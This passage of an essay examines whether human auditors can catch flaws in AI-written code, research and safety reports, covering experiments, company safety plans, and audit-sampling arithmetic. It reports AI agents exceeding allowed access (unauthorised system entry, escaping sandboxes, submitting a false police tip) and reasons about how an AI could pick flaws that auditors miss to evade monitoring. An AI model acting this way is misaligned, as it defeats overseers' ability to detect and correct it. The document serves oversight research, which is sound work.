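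Later experiments may not expose the mistake. Researchers look harder for a bug when a promising method scores badly than when it scores well, so the errors that survive tend to make methods look better than they are. An AI that revises its code until the score improves may also keep a mistake that raises it. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found on review that at least 16% of successful runs on its longest tasks were illegitimate.

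In safety research, the correction may also come too late. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error. They think this could happen without sabotage. Even if the individual studies were correct, they argue, people could combine them into an overconfident assessment.

The argument against relying on results alone is convincing, but it gives weaker support for having people read the code, since a researcher could easily read the scoring program and miss the faulty division. It would be safer to run the program on invented answers, including some blanks, and check the score by hand. A second team could also write its own scoring program from the same description. If the description didn't mention blanks, the two programs might disagree, and the researchers would discover the gap. A second program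 would help less if the same AI wrote both.

Understanding the code is therefore one useful check among several. Because it takes a lot of time, researchers could start with the programs that many results depend on, such as those that calculate scores.

### From ordinary code to scientific results

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested whether one auditing system would work for science as well as for ordinary code. In this system, an AI model audits work by another company's model, and automatic checks handle whatever a program can verify. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the main auditor.

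The ordinary code consisted of short Python functions that had passed the tests Claude could see. A function counted as defective if it then failed a set of hidden tests. The scientific code came from SciCode, a collection of research problems that scientists had divided into steps, with numerical tests for each step. Dong also altered reports of what working programs had calculated and planted faults, such as mixed units, in tables of physical measurements.

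The auditor read each program eight times and each report or table four times. The table below counts an item as flagged if the auditor wanted to block it in at least one reading:

| Work | Checker | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | AI auditor | 30% | 16% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | AI auditor | 88% | 69% |
| Scientific code, with one step as the task | AI auditor | 73% | 36% |
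| Reports that repeat an error consistently | AI auditor | 92% | 16% |
| Reports that repeat an error consistently | Automatic checks | 0% | 0% |
| Data tables | AI auditor | 46% | 3% |
| Data tables | Automatic checks | 66% | 0% |

The auditor distinguished sound scientific code from faulty code better than it did with ordinary code, so these figures don't show supervision getting steadily worse as the work moves away from ordinary code. The comparison isn't fair, though, because a round of tests had already removed the obvious defects from the ordinary code but not from the scientific code.

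The two rows for scientific code cover the same programs. When the instructions described the whole research problem, the auditor sometimes complained that a single step didn't solve all of it. Describing the step as the task nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also seemed to catch fewer defects. An auditor's catch rate can therefore depend a great deal on the wording of the instructions.

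The altered reports most closely resemble the problem with safety research. In 49 of them, the numbers disagreed with one another or with the program's own log, and the automatic checks caught every one. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report, so the automatic checks caught none of them. The AI auditor flagged 23 of these 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

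An auditor can catch a consistent error by redoing the calculation. That was practical here because each program produced one number or a short list. Repeating a large training run would cost far more, so auditors might have to rely on the company's own logs.

Dong also found that the correct behaviour of ordinary code is less clear than it looks. Three families of auditing models repeatedly read the 110 defective functions and never flagged 57 of them. AI raters judged that the task description didn't specify the correct behaviour for 44 of those 57, so a more capable reviewer would not necessarily have done better on them.

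AI models made all the ratings in the study, and one of the raters had also run it, so the figure of 44 is uncertain. The study also had no human auditors, so it can't show how well people would do. SciCode's tests are another weakness, because a separate expert audit found that some of them reject correct solutions. As tests become less reliable, supervision becomes harder to measure as well as to carry out.

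### Mathematics as a second case

AI-written mathematics allows a comparison with a much stronger author. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal model reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

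About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, the proof-checking language. The three withdrawn papers did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean in mathematics. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign.

But Lean code proves only the statement written in it. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers could easily assume that the code covered everything.

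An expert can usually, but not always, tell quickly whether a formal statement matches the paper. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully, and considered the proof's success the best evidence that the definitions were right.

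The proof checker needs checking too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have found flaws in Lean's proof checker. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless asked to.

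Proofs like these count against the idea that supervision must fail once AI becomes much more capable than its supervisors. But they are less reassuring for safety research, because nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem about a real model. A mistaken safety assessment could also do a great deal more harm than a mistaken proof, which does little before someone corrects it.

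### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly at these. When they had frontier agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

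Benchmarks have a similar bias. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate or understate what AI achieves in real use.

If there is such a gap, it weakens the easy-case argument, which depends on the AI being equally capable at everything. AI may be weakest at the work that is hardest to verify. The expert reviewers had no answer key for the research papers but could still see that the papers weren't good enough. For now, experts may find an AI's open-ended research easier to judge than its code, because the research has more obvious faults.

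That advantage could disappear as AI improves. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment in which 12 models, spanning three years of progress, tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The ability seemed to emerge suddenly, but a finer measure would have shown steady improvement years earlier. The first models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

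This was only one task, but a verdict of "rejected" could hide the same kind of progress in AI-written papers. Supervision will get harder when the papers are good enough to persuade experts but still contain serious mistakes, a problem that reviewers of AI-written code already face.

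## What happens to safety plans that rely on human auditors?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use automated monitors to watch their AI models, but people still judge the alarms, weigh the evidence and decide whether to train or release a model. If these human auditors get worse at recognising flaws, the companies' safety plans get weaker. The plans would be weaker still against an AI that planted flaws on purpose. A company could test how well its auditors recognise flaws, but no developer appears to have published the results of such a test.

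### Where the plans need a person

#### Inside the companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. An internal safety advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

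In the first two stages, software monitors everything that OpenAI's most advanced models produce. People could not do this because a model in training takes too many actions for anyone to review one by one. People get involved when the software raises an alarm and when the company decides whether the model may move on.

OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Someone must also judge whether the argument holds, which is a fuzzy task in Leike's sense.

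*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a deployed model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe by acting on its own was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 counted ordinary review of pull requests among its safeguards, along with automated monitoring and reports from employees, according to the newsletter savvymonk. The low catch rates in the code review experiments therefore bear directly on at least one safety plan.

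The same newsletter reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked code edits and commands and flagged about 10,000 a week. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 830 hours a week, the full-time work of about 21 people. Anyone who runs such a monitor has to decide which flags a person will see.

Human judgement can also become more important as models improve. The research group METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on whether the company's models could automate AI research. The models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the tests no longer showed how capable they were. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They probably knew the models better than anyone else, but they were judging their own company's product.

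#### Evaluators from outside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require some independent judgement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some.

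OpenAI announced its own version on November 16, 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

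The dispute matters because auditors learn where to look by talking with staff. An auditor who sees only the evidence a company has selected is like a code reviewer who sees only the diff. Both can judge what they see correctly and still miss a problem elsewhere.

Outside review of the risk reports is more open but partly optional. METR (2026) reviewed the original and revised versions of Anthropic's February sabotage report and listed the differences in an appendix. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, may request an external review of a risk report. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report, though thezvi would have.

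#### The law in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The delay gives companies time to find out what effective oversight requires. A warning about automation bias will not be enough by itself. Participants in the gym experiment knew the automated checks covered only basic functionality, and some relied on them anyway.

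### How late people can learn of a problem

A plan can also fail before auditors get to judge anything, because nobody notices that there is a problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several actions Claude should not have taken on real websites, such as working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified each agency.

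One such action was a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to discover it. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. But a person would have had to see the form within seconds to stop it from going out, and nobody at the company saw it for weeks.

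Regular reports would not have revealed it much sooner. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and the August report covered events up to July 15, three days before the tip.

In another case, the delay was longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told the tests were simulations, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did, found three of the incidents. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Staff found that incident in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

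This is a good argument for outside auditors, although it is only one case. Preparing the evidence for someone else exposed the gap, so METR did not have to find the incident itself.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. The company therefore had little choice but to use Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, even though a reviewer from the same model family may share the author's blind spots.

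Sometimes nothing reaches the reviewers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons did not run on around 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the records that would have sent suspicious conversations for review, so more skilled reviewers would have made no difference.

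### When a flaw may be deliberate

The catch rates in experiments on code review mostly describe accidental flaws, or flaws that researchers chose for a test. They are a reasonable guide to what share of future accidental flaws a reviewer will catch, but a poor one when the code's author wants a flaw to go unnoticed, because such an author would choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

In the gym experiment, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects overall, but only one of the 12 (8%) that involved back-to-back classes. An author who knew this and wanted to get a defect past them would have used that kind every time, so the relevant rate would have been 8%. A long record of successful reviews would not reveal this weakness, because almost all the defects in it would be honest mistakes.

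In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. The website incidents are much milder. Claude was getting round obstacles while doing its tasks, and Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents.

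Harm can also build up from steps that look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model working alone for long periods sometimes took a series of actions that were each acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that examines the whole sequence. Code reviewers usually see one pull request at a time, so they could similarly miss a flaw spread over several changes.

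#### A human precedent

People have planted flaws in software too. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years, won its maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into other people's computers.

Code review did not expose the backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by investigating why logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. If it had not slowed the computer down, it could have spread much further.

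The case is mainly evidence of how good work reduces scrutiny. It is weak evidence of how well careful reviewers recognise deliberate flaws, because a trusted maintainer of a small volunteer project could publish new versions with hardly any independent review. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered. A coding agent can build up a record of thousands of sound changes in weeks, and people may relax their scrutiny in response, as one regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had done.

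#### Trusted monitoring

In trusted monitoring, a company uses an AI model it believes is safe, usually a weaker one, to check the output of a stronger model it does not trust. Experiments with deliberately flawed code have combined this method with a small number of human audits.

A weaker model is appealing as a monitor because it costs little to run on every change and isn't prone to boredom. But like any weak reviewer, it needs an independent check to determine whether a plausible change is sound. Companies also have to test the monitor against determined attempts to defeat it. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that the company's testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

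### How much can occasional audits catch?

Suppose auditors examine a random share *a* of all changes, and recognise a share *c* of the bad ones they examine. They then catch any given bad change with probability *ac* and miss it with probability 1 − *ac*. If an AI makes *n* bad changes, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *ac*)ⁿ.

With audits of 5% of changes, a catch rate of 60% and 20 bad changes, this is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If the catch rate falls to 30%, it is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. The table shows other cases, including the 8% from the hardest gym task:

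| Bad changes | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% | 8% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 33% |

Random audits are likely to catch an AI that misbehaves often, but not one that misbehaves only once. If a single bad change could cause a disaster, auditing 5% of changes offers almost no protection, however skilled the auditors are.

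Only the product of *a* and *c* matters, so a company can make up for a halved catch rate by doubling the number of audits. At 3,000 changes a month, that means 300 audits instead of 150, which would take twice as much time from people who are already scarce.

Catching one flaw may be enough if it leads the company to re-examine everything the AI has done. But the auditor has to suspect that the flaw was deliberate. Accidental flaws are so common that most auditors would fix the one they found and move on, and the other 19 would remain.

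#### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the auditors have an independent chance of catching each bad change. That assumption fails if the flaws resemble one another. Suppose auditors recognise every flaw of six kinds out of ten and no flaws of the other four. Their average catch rate is 60%, as before. If all 20 bad changes contain the same kind of flaw, picked at random, the chance of catching at least one is 0.6 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or 38% instead of 46%. With 100 bad changes it is 60% instead of 95%, and it can never go higher, because four times out of ten the flaw is a kind the auditors would miss even if they read every change. If the AI picks the kind of flaw deliberately, the chance could be zero.

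Independence also fails when one tired or trusting auditor handles all the changes, or when the choice of what to audit is predictable.

#### When it is too pessimistic

Auditors can do much better than the table suggests if something directs them to the bad changes. The *a* in the formula is the share of bad changes that reach an auditor. If a monitor sends half of them to a person, the chance of catching at least one of 20 is over 99% at a catch rate of 60%, and 96% at 30%. A good monitor could therefore make up for a large decline in the auditors' skill, as long as the AI makes many bad changes. If it makes only one, halving the catch rate halves the chance of catching it, from 30% to 15%.

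### Must a person object, or approve?

The arithmetic covers what auditors notice. When they notice nothing, the plan's rules determine what happens. Under some plans, work continues unless a person objects, and under others it waits until a person approves.

OpenAI had an incident of the first kind on September 20, 2026. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

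The company now stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't include the time a person takes to decide to give the order. In September, people needed far longer than 35 seconds, although part of the delay may have been technical.

Other safeguards also stop the AI before involving a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session, and the user then decides whether it continues.

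| The auditor | Work continues unless someone objects | Work waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Has no time to look | The flaw gets through | The work waits |
| Looks but can't tell | The flaw probably gets through | The work waits, if the auditor admits the doubt |
| Is wrongly confident that the work is sound | The flaw gets through | The flaw gets through |
| Wrongly suspects sound work | The work stops | The work waits |

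Requiring approval helps with the kinds of failure in the first two rows but not the third, which was the most common in the gym experiment. Holding back every solution with a confidence rating below 4 out of 5 would have stopped only about a fifth of the unfixed silent defects and would have delayed some correct solutions.

Approval can also become a habit, and some approvals in Reviewsaur's sample came too fast for anyone to have read the code. The user who decides whether a paused session may continue is also usually the person who wants the task finished. Developers have the same conflict of interest when they review changes they asked an agent to make.

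It makes sense to require approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as releasing a model or giving it wider access, and to let people object afterwards when a mistake is easy to reverse. Companies could not require approval for every action, because the approvers would soon have the same backlog as code reviewers and the same temptation to clear it quickly.

### The argument from declining skill

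Several engineers at Anthropic feared that relying on Claude would cost them the skills they need to supervise it. Applied to safety plans, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Safety plans need people who can recognise serious flaws in AI work.
2. People learn and keep this ability mainly by doing similar work themselves.
3. AI is taking over that work.
4. Future auditors will therefore recognise a smaller share of flaws than today's.
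5. Nobody will notice, because a missed flaw usually leaves no trace.
6. The plans will therefore become less safe while looking the same on paper.

Critics of the first premise can point out that people are only one layer of protection. If an auditor misses something, isolation, classifiers and monitors may still prevent the harm. This is a good answer when a model tries to reach the internet, but a weaker one when the decision is whether to release a model, because a few people have to interpret the results from all the other layers.

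The second premise has some support from Bainbridge's work on industrial plants and from Shen and Tamkin's trial with junior engineers. But auditors might learn the job by doing it, and they may not always need to be good at the work they audit. A food inspector doesn't have to be a good cook, because inspectors can rely on laboratory tests and written standards. AI auditors can probably manage without being good programmers where they have equivalents, such as official tests or machine-checked proofs. Otherwise, they have to draw on their own knowledge of how such work goes wrong.

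Few people dispute the third premise for programming, but companies have some choice in whether the trend it describes continues. A company that needs 50 good auditors can pay 50 people to keep writing code, even if agents could write it faster.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because nobody has measured such a decline in experienced engineers. Auditors will also have better AI tools, so a person and an AI together may catch more than a more skilled person could alone.

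Yet the catch rate could fall even if auditors lose no skill. Suppose agents make 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and auditors catch 80% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones. They catch 48 + 12 = 60 of the 100 flaws. If better agents stop making the easy flaws, the same auditors catch 12 of the remaining 40, and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%.

This reduces the number of accidental flaws that get through from 40 to 28, but it doesn't help with deliberate ones. An AI that wanted to avoid detection would have chosen flaws that are hard to detect from the start, so the 60% figure never applied to it. The fear of declining skill may therefore distract from the simpler problem that auditors may not be good enough even now.

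The evidence for the fifth premise is strong. Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to what they have missed, and they seldom find out later. This premise is also the easiest to make false, because a company can plant flaws and count how many its auditors find. Companies that did this would see the decline and could respond to it, so the conclusion would no longer follow.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

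#### Testing auditors with known flaws

Airports routinely do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and tells the screener straight away whether they spotted the fake. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and gives their managers a catch rate. It also makes threats appear more often, which helps because people tend to miss what they're searching for more often when it rarely appears.

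Some evidence suggests that a similar approach would help with code. Participants in the gym experiment fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after receiving feedback, although practice may explain part of the gain. No one seems to have tested whether such an improvement lasts.

Even if it doesn't, the tests would still measure the catch rate, provided they are large enough. An auditor team that finds 12 of 20 planted flaws has a measured rate of 60%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, a company would need about 40 planted flaws before and 40 after. It would also have to include sound work, since otherwise auditors could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Finally, the company would have to remove every planted flaw before the code goes into use.

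Researchers could test auditors of safety reports in the same way, by changing a result and seeing whether the auditors object. Dong did this with AI auditors and short scientific reports, but not with people. The main weakness of any such test is that it contains only flaws somebody thought of. A team that does well may still miss the flaws a stronger AI would choose, so its score is best treated as an upper limit.

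#### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The equivalent for auditors would be to spend some hours every week writing and debugging code without AI.

The evidence for practicing without AI is better for beginners than for experienced people. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports it for junior engineers learning a new tool, but nobody has measured how much practice an experienced auditor would need. One day a week would take a fifth of an auditor's working time, which is a lot for an untested benefit, though it is easier to justify for people still in training. Simulators are also limited because, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen.

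#### Protected review time

Participants in the gym experiment spent longer on the silent defects they fixed than on those they missed. But careful people may work more slowly, so giving everyone more time might not have helped as much as this difference suggests. Many of those who failed ran only generic checks, and they might have used another hour to run more of them.

Protected time has better support as a way to keep review from getting worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer did not comment on more pull requests as the workload grew. People seem to have a limited amount of attention for review that doesn't increase with the workload.

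For decisions about whole models, developers have to schedule time for review. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to investigate the September incident and add blocks in two independent layers. Amodei's proposed limits on how fast AI may improve itself could also give auditors more time, but only if auditors have the access and staff to use it.

#### Senior approval

One company in Chen and Stratton's interviews began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after a series of outages. The evidence for this natural response is weak. Advanced programmers did better than beginners in the gym experiment, but more experienced professionals did not clearly do better in the study by Tufano and colleagues.

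Senior approval also gives more work to the people with the least time. It is more practical for decisions about whether to release a model, because there are only a few a year and a safety group or board committee can spend days on each. But senior people are usually further from the details and depend on summaries others write, increasingly with AI's help. They also became senior by doing the work that agents now do, and a company that relies on them will eventually have to replace them.
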